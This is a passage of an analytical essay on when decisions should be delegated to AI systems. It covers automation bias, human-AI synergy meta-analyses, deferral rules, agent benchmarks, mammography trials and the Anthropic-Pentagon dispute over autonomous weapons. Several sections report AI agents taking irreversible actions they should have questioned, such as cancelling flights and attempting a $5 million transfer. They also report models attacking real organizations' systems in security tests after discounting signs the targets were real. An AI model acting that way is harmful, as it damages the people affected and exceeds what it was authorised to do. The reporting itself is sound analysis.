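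Disagreeing with the system can also be risky for the person who does it. If a judge follows a recommendation to release someone who then commits a crime, she can point to the recommendation. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, and Albright suggests that they did so by changing the consequences judges face for their decisions.

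Fear of blame can also make judges follow a system more closely without making them more accurate. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards.

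US immigration officers provided an example of review as a formality. They used a risk assessment tool to help decide whom to detain, and in June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release for anyone. The people in custody had presumably not suddenly become more dangerous, so officers who judged each case for themselves should have overridden the tool far more often. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that they did so only slightly more often, and that supervisors became more likely to reverse the officers who chose release.

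Experiments can measure automation bias more directly by recording what people think before they see the system's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts looked at tissue images and estimated whether the share of tumor cells was above or below 25 percent. They then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer. In 29 of these they corrected a mistake, but in 38 they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more common, but when they happened under time pressure, the experts' estimates were further from the truth.

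The researchers report automation bias in 7 percent of assessments (38 of 560). This understates how persuasive the bad advice was, because many of the 560 assessments involved good advice or an expert who was already wrong. The rate also depends on how often the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of another pathology system in which doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 0.6 percent of observations, and improvements were more common than losses. A good system misleads doctors less often, though they might still be unable to catch its rare mistakes.

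The evidence is mixed on whether explaining an AI's advice helps people correct its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Most trials are also badly suited to detecting a gradual loss of vigilance. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behavior changes with repeated use. A doctor may check the first ten recommendations carefully and the next thousand hardly at all, or may learn over time which ones to distrust. Researchers cannot distinguish these two patterns if they treat every decision in a trial alike. Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and stopping the assistance at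 different times for different people, so that researchers can compare new users with experienced ones and see how people perform after losing the system.

### Do people and systems do better together?

Many laboratory experiments compare people working alone with people working with AI, and some also test the AI alone. A person and an AI have synergy if they do better together than either does alone. For example, a hospital's AI might diagnose 85 percent of patients correctly and its doctors 75 percent. If the doctors reach 80 percent by using the AI, they have improved, but there is no synergy, and the hospital would make fewer errors by letting the AI decide.

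To combine experiments that measure performance in different ways, researchers convert each result to a common scale. One such measure is Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures how much scores vary within the groups. *J* corrects for small samples and is about 0.98 for two groups of 20 people. Suppose people working alone average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. If people working with AI average 65, *g* is about 0.5. A negative *g* means group 1 did worse.

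Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 such results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70 percent of people without it. But among the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse on average than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, with a *g* of −0.35.

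The same researchers published a similar analysis in 2024, mostly about older kinds of AI. The two analyses share almost no studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Combination compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The loss looks larger in 2026, but the earlier figure falls within the margin of error (−0.52 to −0.18). It is more telling that the loss persisted after AI became much more capable and could discuss its answers in plain language.

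*AI Consilium* reviews three randomized trials in which doctors used AI for diagnosis or treatment decisions. AI improved the doctors' performance in two of them and made no significant difference to the main result in the third. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of the three.

The figure of −0.35 calls for caution. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and researchers may be more likely to run that test when they expect the AI to do well. Leaving out eight experiments with extreme results shrinks the loss to −0.20. Results also differ across experiments far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office.

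AI agents carried out the review, including finding the papers, choosing which to include and extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an agent from another company's model family checked further samples. That agent agreed with 83 percent of the decisions about which full papers to include, and its disagreements were over papers it could not open. It found no wrong numbers in its sample. Vaccaro and colleagues call their own checks a sanity check and want larger, independent ones.

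The definition of synergy also puts the combination at a slight disadvantage. It compares the combination with either people alone or the AI alone, whichever scored higher in the experiment, and the higher score is more likely to have been raised by chance. Suppose that all three are equally good. If the scores for people alone and the AI alone have the same standard error *s* (the typical size of the chance variation), the higher one will exceed the true value by about 0.56 × *s* on average. With 30 people per group, *s* is about 0.18 standard deviations, so the combination would get a *g* of about −0.10 on average. The effect shrinks in large experiments and almost disappears when either people or the AI are clearly better than the other, so it could explain some of the shortfall but probably not most of it.

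Vaccaro and colleagues also found that AI helped people much more when it was better than they were at the task. Synergy was greater when people and AI did different parts of the work than when they both worked on the same thing. These comparisons were exploratory, and the experiments differed in other ways too.

### Knowing when to trust the advice

A person who receives advice from a system has to decide whether to believe it, which may be no easier than the original problem. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people do this, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and the risk of rearrest. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. When it disagreed with a person's first answer, the person switched only 34 percent of the time if the AI was right, and rejected its advice 80 percent of the time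 if it was wrong.

In 100 typical cases, the AI would be right and the person wrong in about 21, and the person right and the AI wrong in about 13. The person would accept about 7 of the 21 corrections and give up about 3 right answers, for a net gain of roughly 4. Always following the AI would gain 21 right answers and lose 13, a net gain of 8. Someone who knew exactly when to trust it would gain all 21. People in these studies rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, which seems at odds with the research on automation bias. But many of them had formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's, while an official who approves recommendations all day may never form one.

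Berger and colleagues suggest having a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's advice. In calculations using the same data, this method beat giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needs a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task.

Asking a second person does better overall because the AI is usually right, but it corrects fewer of the AI's errors than giving one person the final say, which is a drawback for anyone worried about unusual cases. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people who received its advice and could stick to their own view. People and AI systems tend to find the same cases hard, so a second opinion often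 repeats the error.

Human and machine judgements can be better together than either alone if a statistical rule combines them. *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, from the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, describes research in which a formula that weighted the judgements by their confidence achieved this even on tasks where the machine was already superior. This fits Dawes's view that people are better at supplying information than at combining it. By contrast, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that in fact-checking, showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of letting the AI decide some cases and people decide the rest.

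## Calculating who should decide which cases

Premise 4 is that people who keep a decision gain more than they lose, and that no division of the work does better. In the thousand bail hearings imagined earlier, the program made 60 fewer mistakes than the judge on ordinary cases and 10 more on unusual ones. If all mistakes are equally bad, the program is better. The judge is better only if a mistake on an unusual case is more than six times as bad as one on an ordinary case.

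### The break-even share of unusual cases

The same comparison works for any decision, given four numbers:

- *q* is the share of cases that are unusual.
- *a* is the system's advantage on ordinary cases (the person's error rate minus the system's).
- *b* is the person's advantage on unusual cases (the system's error rate minus the person's).
- *k* is how many times costlier a mistake is on an unusual case than on an ordinary one.

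Per case, the system saves (1 − *q*) × *a* on the ordinary cases and loses *q* × *k* × *b* on the unusual ones. It does better than the person when the saving is larger than the loss, which is when

*q* < *a* / (*a* + *k* × *b*)

Suppose the system gets 4 percent of ordinary cases and 40 percent of unusual cases wrong, while the person gets 10 percent and 15 percent wrong. Then *a* is 0.06 and *b* is 0.25. If all mistakes are equally serious (*k* = 1), the system is the better choice as long as fewer than about 19 percent of cases are unusual. If mistakes on unusual cases are ten times as serious, it is the better choice only if fewer than about 2.3 percent of cases are unusual.

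So two people who agree on every error rate can still disagree about who should decide, because they disagree about *k*. No experiment can settle the value of *k*, since it is a judgement about how bad different mistakes are. Needlessly jailing the man with the discharge papers is about as bad as needlessly jailing anyone else, so *k* may be close to 1 for that kind of bail decision. In an emergency room, an ordinary mistake might be an unnecessary blood test and a mistake on an unusual case might be a death, so *k* could be in the hundreds. Defenders of human decisions often describe one terrible mistake in a strange case, which makes a high *k* feel natural but doesn't justify it. When defenders of automation quote average error rates, they assume that *k* is 1.

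### Passing some cases to a person

Under a deferral rule, a system decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. Suppose 5 percent of cases are unusual, *k* is 10, and the error rates are as before. The system recognizes and passes on 80 percent of the unusual cases, but also wrongly passes on 10 percent of the ordinary ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases, counting a mistake on an ordinary case as 1 and a mistake on an unusual case as 10.

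| Who decides | Mistakes on 950 ordinary cases | Mistakes on 50 unusual cases | Total cost | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 38 | 20 | 238 | 0.238 |
| Person alone | 95 | 7.5 | 170 | 0.170 |
| System, with deferral | 43.7 | 10 | 143.7 | 0.144 |

The system alone makes the fewest mistakes on ordinary cases but has the highest total cost. Deferral has the lowest total cost, and the person reviews only 135 of the 1,000 cases. With these numbers, premise 4 fails, even though the person alone has a lower total cost than the system alone.

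That result depends on how many unusual cases the system catches. Compared with having a person decide everything, deferral reduces the loss by 0.06 for each ordinary case the system keeps, or about 51 for all 855. Each unusual case it wrongly keeps adds 2.5 (0.25 × 10) to the loss, so about 20 of these would cancel the reduction. The system must therefore catch at least 30 of the 50 unusual cases (break-even is just under 59 percent). Otherwise, the person should decide everything. If 10 percent of cases were unusual instead of 5, the system would have to catch 81 percent of them.

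Doing better than the system working alone is much easier, since catching 3 of the 50 is enough. Almost any sensible rule for passing cases on would therefore help an office that already uses a system with no human involved, but an office that now relies on people should demand a good one.

The catch rate is also the hardest of these numbers to know. An office can measure *a* from its ordinary records. It can count the unusual cases that reached a person, but the ones the system kept look like any other case in the files. In the example, 10 of the 865 cases the system keeps are unusual. To find them, the office would have to give people a random sample of those cases and hope that they notice the roughly one in ninety that is unusual. *q* has the same problem, because nobody can count the unusual cases without counting the missed ones. An automatic rule that tries to learn from experience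 may not solve this either. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a setting in which the system learns how accurate it is from human feedback that arrives late and covers only some of the cases.

The person's error rates can also change. According to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026), most research on deferral assumes that the person is equally reliable all the time, although reliability varies with tiredness and bias. The paper's method uses the person's recent performance to decide whether to hand over a case, and it outperformed earlier methods at classifying images, diagnosing patients and detecting hate speech. Deferral could itself make the person more or less reliable. A judge who hears 135 cases instead of 1,000 has more time for each, but she may lose her sense of what an ordinary case looks like.

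### Whether systems know which cases to pass on

The simplest rule is to accept the system's confident answers and send the rest to a person. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that confident mistakes then go through without anyone seeing them. An image classifier's confidence is usually the probability it gives its top answer. Researchers have tried many more sophisticated scores, but *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that these have rarely been better at spotting mistakes. It also cites a comparison on medical images in which no score was best across all settings once conditions had changed. However, Shin and Kim's own detector matched or beat plain confidence in 382 of 385 tests on images unlike those the classifiers had learned from.

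This task is harder for agents built on language models, because they act as well as answer. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was fine to carry out. The other differed by one change that should have made the agent refuse or ask, such as a missing detail or two records that contradicted each other. On average, the models went ahead with 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have done and held back on 59.1 percent of the others.

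The 59.1 percent figure happens to be almost exactly the break-even catch rate in the example. But these agents also left more ordinary tasks undone than the example assumes. If each such failure counts as a case passed to a person, the average model would bring the cost to 0.175 per case, slightly worse than the person alone. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which held back correctly most often (79 percent), would bring it to 0.153, which is better than the person alone. This is only an illustration, because the error rates are invented and real unusual cases may be harder to recognize than problems planted in a test.

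Companies have since replaced most of the leading models in that test, and the newer ones may do better, but general progress doesn't guarantee it. Liu and colleagues found that a model that could do a task was no more likely to hold back when given a flawed version of it. Newer Claude and Gemini models had become better at holding back, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at acting but worse at holding back. When the warning sign appeared partway through a task, 74 percent of the failures came after the agent had read it, so lack of information was often not the problem.

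Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask for help. People hid three to five problems in each programming or database task, such as an unspecified time limit, and the agents could ask a simulated colleague questions. The four models asked about only 14 to 61 percent of the problems, and many of their questions were irrelevant. Opus 4.6, the best performer on the database tasks, found 61 percent of the problems when it could explore the database first and 11 percent when it had only the written task. An office that sorts cases when they arrive may therefore miss many that prove unusual only after work on them begins. The skill seems trainable, since a fairly small model improved at both kinds of task after practice that rewarded good questions.

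### What testing can establish

Before an office delegates a decision, it can test the system on past or simulated cases. If the system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it handles *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* cases without a failure, the office can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that the system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, the office needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If the system fails once, the office needs about 47,000 cases in total to support the same claim.

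This assumes that the cases are independent. If a tester makes 30,000 cases by changing the names and dates in 100 basic stories, a system that handles one version of a story will probably handle the other 299 too. The test is then closer to 100 independent cases than to 30,000, and 100 cases without a failure only put the failure rate below about 3 percent.

Future cases must also resemble the test cases, and unusual ones do not. If 5 percent of the 30,000 cases are unusual, the test includes 1,500 of them, and seeing no failures shows only that the failure rate for unusual cases is below 1 in 500. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take 600,000 cases. Even that would be weak evidence about a particular kind of surprise. Something that happens once in 10,000 cases would appear about three times in a test of 30,000, and something that has never happened, such as the next pandemic,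 would not appear at all.

The system must stay the same as well. Srivastava (2026) argues in *R-BED* that an office deploys a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and data, so evidence about the model alone is not enough. He proposes recording which parts each piece of evidence depends on and when that evidence expires. An office that changed a tool would repeat only the tests that involved it. This sensibly avoids both trusting old tests forever and repeating every test after each update, though nobody has yet shown that it leads to better decisions.

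People could not pass a test this strict either. A judge who hears 2,000 cases a year would need 15 years without a failure to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000. An office that demands such proof only from a system holds it to a stricter standard than its staff. There is some reason to do so when the system will decide far more cases than any one person could, because even rare failures would then happen regularly. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the judge would fail once in five years on average, while a system deciding ten million cases a year would fail a thousand times a year.

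### The cost of waiting and of mistakes that last

So far the calculation has ignored the harm done by waiting for a person. Often there is some, because a defendant waits in a cell until a judge is available and a patient gets sicker until a doctor looks at the scan. Suppose the delay adds harm *w* to each case that goes to a person, on the scale where an ordinary mistake does harm 1. In the example, the person's advantage over the system alone is 0.068 per case before counting delay. If *w* is greater than 0.068, about 7 percent of the harm of an ordinary mistake, the system should decide every case rather than the person.

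Delay affects deferral much less, because only 135 of the 1,000 cases have to wait. Deferral outperforms the system alone until *w* reaches about 0.70. This is a strong argument for dividing the work wherever people are slow or scarce.

People have limited time for the cases sent to them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a manager whose agents each handle a different purchase and sometimes lack a piece of information. An agent can search for it or ask the manager. If it finds the answer itself, the manager has more time for the other agents, so the best rule for one agent depends on how busy the manager is and what the other agents need. Once an agent has finished the rest of its work, the best choice between searching again and asking also depends on how many searches have already failed. If agents always asked when in doubt, the most urgent question could be left waiting behind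 trivial ones.

Whether people can undo a mistake also affects *k*. If people who suffer a mistake in an unusual case can appeal, and three quarters of these mistakes are put right quickly and cheaply, the effective *k* falls from 10 to 2.5. The share of unusual cases at which the system stops being the better choice then rises from 2.3 percent to almost 9 percent. A lender can reconsider a loan it wrongly refused, but a court that releases a man it wrongly jailed cannot give him back the week he spent in jail or the job he lost because of it.

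It would help if systems were more careful with actions that cannot be undone. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, agents held back about as often on tasks that would change something, such as sending an email, as on tasks that only called for a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Three tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have questioned, and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

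An office can deal with this by taking the choice away from the agent. Srivastava recommends limits that apply whatever the model produces, such as a server check that rejects any refund above a set amount. A bank could let an agent pay bills of up to $500 and require a person's approval for anything larger. The limit works even if the agent doesn't recognize an unusual case, so it protects against mistakes that deferral misses, as long as the person approving the payment checks it.

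### The same mistake in many places

Because the calculation uses averages, it can miss the risk of many failures at once when one system replaces many people. Suppose 1,000 offices each have a 1 percent chance of a serious failure this year. If their staff fail independently, about 10 offices will fail, and almost certainly no more than 25. If all 1,000 instead use one system that fails everywhere at once, there is a 99 percent chance that no office will fail and a 1 percent chance that all of them will. The average is 10 failures in both cases. Neighboring offices can take over the work when 10 fail, but there are none left to do so if all 1,000 fail.

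Firms that share a decision program are also more likely to all reject the same person by mistake. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to four firms and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the firms make their mistakes independently, all four will reject her about once in 10,000 times. If they all use one program that gives every firm the same answer, all four will reject her once in 10 times, even though the error rate per application is the same. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal version of this worry to 2021 work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, which showed that a shared scoring rule could look best to each employer and still leave everyone worse off overall than separate, less consistent judgements would.

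*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied employers that use models from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through games. Among people who applied for four positions, 10 percent were rejected for all of them. Few had been assessed by exactly the same model twice, but applicants can take the tests only once every 330 days, so different models use the same performance. One poor performance can therefore affect someone's applications for most of a year. Four human screeners would presumably have rejected some of these applicants too, so the 10 percent does not measure the harm done by employers sharing a vendor.

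Evidence from hiring gives some support to Solove and Matsumi's point that people's biases vary. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites a large experiment in which employers called back Black applicants less often than White ones, but the gap differed greatly between employers. If employers used AI instead, buying it from different companies might not preserve this variety, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies built them.

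Not everyone accepts that sharing a system is worse. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that it makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and argues that its effects on people's control over their own prospects are mixed. A single system may be easier for applicants to learn about, but also easier to cheat. It is also possible to correct a shared system's repeated mistakes all at once, which nobody can do with thousands of doctors. When the manufacturer of the health-care tool that predicted costs tried a new target, that one change removed most of the bias for millions of patients.

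It is probably sensible to treat a shared system's failures as more harmful than the average would indicate until someone has looked for them, and to introduce the system in a few places first. A limited introduction reduces the damage from a shared failure and leaves other offices for comparison.

### Dividing the work in breast screening

The best evidence on a real division of labor comes from breast screening. In many European programs, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), although more than 99 percent of the women have no cancer. In a Swedish trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, roughly the riskiest tenth. The radiologists saw the scores, and the system also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher. In the comparison group, two radiologists read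 each mammogram without AI.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported interim results for about 80,000 women. Radiologists did 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without it, a reduction of 44 percent. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, followed all roughly 106,000 women to see which cancers screening had missed. Screening found 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and false alarms were equally common in both groups. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were slightly less common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76), though that difference could be due to chance.

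Premise 4 is therefore false for this decision as Swedish radiologists used to make it, because dividing the work with the system found more cancers with much less labor. The trial did not test full delegation, since the system decided how much human attention each woman got but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. We also can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from sorting the mammograms, from the marks, or from the instruction to call back nearly all women in the riskiest 1 percent. All the readings took place at one center, where only experienced radiologists read mammograms alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

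A German study comes closer to delegation. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites where radiologists could choose, for each mammogram, whether to use an AI system. The system labeled 57 percent of all mammograms "normal". It also alerted radiologists if they saw nothing wrong in an image that it rated highly suspicious.

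Among the 260,739 women whose radiologists used the system, these alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms the system labeled normal, or about one in 7,700. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read those mammograms. Screening would have found 16.7 percent more cancers than without AI, slightly below the 17.6 percent gain when people read everything, and it would have called back 15 percent fewer women.

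The 20 cancers may understate what delegation would miss. Radiologists who worked without the system, and could not see its labels, found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that it had labeled normal. At that rate, the other group would have had about 36. Radiologists who saw the label spent less time on those images and may have overlooked some cancers as a result. The numbers are small, though, and the two groups were not randomly assigned, so they may have differed in other ways. Even 36 missed cancers would be far fewer than 204, but a woman whose cancer was missed might reasonably object that no person had looked at her mammogram.

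Other trials have divided the work differently. In a Swedish study summarized in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, and the AI alone found about as many as the pair did. Screening suits this kind of experiment because the images are alike, the question is narrow, and follow-up eventually reveals most mistakes, including those on women nobody called back. Bail courts lack such follow-up because of the selective labels problem.

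### Independent judgements with a tie-breaker

Deferral relies on the system to identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. Berger and colleagues propose using disagreement to find these cases instead. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. The first person doesn't see the AI's answer, so it cannot sway them. However, a person has to look at every case, and two people have to look at some.

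If everyone's mistakes are independent, the accuracy is easy to work out. Let *h* be the chance that a person is right and *m* the chance that the AI is right. The final answer is right if both are right at the start, or if they disagree and the second person is right:

accuracy = *h* × *m* + *h* × [*h* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*) × *m*]

One person and the AI can judge each case independently, with a second person deciding when they disagree. If people are right 80 percent of the time and the AI 85 percent, the share of correct decisions is 0.68 + 0.8 × (0.12 + 0.17), or about 91 percent. The second person is needed in 29 percent of cases. A majority vote of three people would be right just under 90 percent of the time and need more human work.

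In practice, people and AI systems often make mistakes on the same cases, which shrinks the gain. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to six sets of real decisions, on skin cancer, fake videos, world events and rearrest. The method beat a majority vote of three people by between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgements, but the AI alone did better than the method in all six sets.

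The later comparison with AI advice supports the same conclusion. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed with it, the second person sided with the AI 71 percent of the time. Together with the earlier results, this means the final answer is right in about 77 of 100 cases, the same as with the AI alone. An office that cares only about the number of correct answers might let the AI decide alone and save the money it would spend on people.

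An office may still have reasons to use this method. The law may require a person to approve each decision, and at least one person always agrees with the outcome. The office can also choose which mistakes to avoid. If missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm, it can set the AI to call a scan suspicious on slight evidence, so that two people must more often agree before a patient is cleared. The choice of tie-breaker also matters. Compared with receiving AI advice, people in the weakest third gained 17 percentage points when someone from the strongest third broke ties. When a weak performer broke ties, people at every level did slightly worse than with advice. A hospital could let junior doctors read first and keep its best specialist for the disagreements.

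The method can beat both people and AI when they are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that even when the AI's exact accuracy is unknown, some way of combining its judgments with a person's is sure to help if their errors tend to go in opposite directions and the AI is at least somewhat informative. If their errors tend to go the same way, a guaranteed gain requires a more accurate AI or a less accurate person, which starts to favor automation over combining them.

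Byun and Wilder found that people and language models erred in the same direction on forecasting and social science questions. Telling the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it. Byun and Wilder suggest that developers train models to supply what people lack, not just to be right more often.

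## The argument applied to weapons, driving and prescriptions

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons, while Utah let an AI system start renewing prescriptions under doctors' supervision. By then Waymo's taxis had driven more than 100 million miles without a person at the wheel. These decisions were based on different premises and very different amounts of evidence.

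### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He described fully autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets with no person involved. He wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that without proper oversight such weapons could not match the critical judgement that trained troops show every day. But he also wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", and that Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable but the Pentagon had not accepted.

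The statement contains most of the argument from cognitive inferiority, namely that AI systems lack a general ability, that this makes them worse at choosing targets, and that troops use the ability well. It also implies premise 4, since Amodei calls partly autonomous weapons, such as those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. He accepts a division of labor as long as a person stays involved in the decision to attack.

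Anthropic also refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, but mainly for a different reason. Amodei considers it incompatible with democratic values and points out that powerful AI can combine scattered, harmless records into a full picture of anyone's life. A better model would strengthen this objection, even though it would weaken the case against autonomous weapons.

The statement gives no error rates for models or for troops. Anthropic may have had unpublished test results, and a developer is well placed to know its own product's faults. Some public evidence came later, when Anthropic's models made a mistake about whom they were allowed to attack during security tests and attacked real organizations' computers. But a misconfigured hacking test is very different from combat, and it doesn't show how often soldiers make similar mistakes.

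The Pentagon's case was mostly about who should set the limits. It wanted contracts to allow "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, according to *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, accused Amodei of wanting to control the US military personally. Behind the insult is a serious argument that a government, unlike a software supplier, answers to voters for how it fights. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to remove people from targeting decisions. If so, the immediate disagreement was about whether a supplier may make keeping them there a condition of the contract.

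In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designation in two courts. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic won the first case in August. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" and could not articulate a basis for believing Anthropic would sabotage its model (Associated Press, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance'*, 2026). Anthropic lost the second case in September, when a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2-1 for the government under a 2018 law on government purchasing security. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models"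 might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear it, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

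Lin ruled on whether the government may punish a company for its views, and the appeals court ruled on whether Hegseth had the power to exclude a supplier on grounds of national security. Neither court decided whether AI is reliable enough to choose targets, so neither the August ruling nor the September ruling is evidence of whether autonomous weapons are ready.

The appeals court's worry is still relevant to delegation, because a model that refuses a legitimate order has also failed. If a ship's missile defence shuts down during an attack, the crew may die. But commanders can plan around a use that a contract rules out in advance, which they cannot do with a model that stops without warning. Government lawyers also told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. If so, there is reason to doubt that the Pentagon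 could tell when a model was fit to fire weapons.

### Soldiers and machines

The older debate over autonomous weapons makes the comparison missing from this dispute, between machines and the people they would replace. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear or anger, and because it does not have to protect itself, it can hold its fire until the target is more certain. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians and fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that civilians deserve dignity and respect. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against the laws of war and blocks any that violate them.

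The computer scientist Noel Sharkey replied that such rules are useless to a machine that cannot tell whom they protect. His examples in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) were children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. A sensor can detect the rifles and the gathering, but a soldier understands what is going on. Sharkey added that the law offers programmers little help, because it defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant and has no formula for how many civilian deaths a military gain can justify.

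Arkin was attacking premise 3 and Sharkey was defending premise 2, so both could be right. A soldier may know that a prisoner is harmless and still shoot him in revenge. A robot would not act out of revenge, but it might fail to recognize that the man had surrendered. Soldiers' crimes therefore do not show that robots would do better.

Both arguments are now dated. Sharkey wrote before AI models could describe a photograph of a funeral, though describing a clear photograph is much easier than interpreting blurred drone video from a place where the enemy stages funerals as cover. Arkin also expected robots to avoid the human habit of explaining away evidence that contradicts existing beliefs, but Anthropic's models did something very similar in the security tests when they discounted signs that their targets were real.

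To settle part of the question, researchers could show soldiers and a system the same recorded encounters, including surrenders and ambushes, and count the wrongful attacks and missed threats for each. If the system made clearly fewer of both errors, that would undermine Amodei's reason for refusing, though it wouldn't settle whether he should stop refusing. The result would also go out of date faster than most, because enemies who learned which cues the system uses would change their behavior.

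Leaving the final decision to a person may preserve less human judgement than it seems to. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) considers agents built on language models that would combine reports from drones, radar, patrols and intercepted messages into one picture for a commander. Suppose a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted request for fuel implies a different number of trucks. The agent decides which report to trust, whether to send another drone and what the disagreement means. The commander then approves or rejects a target using a picture that already reflects those decisions.

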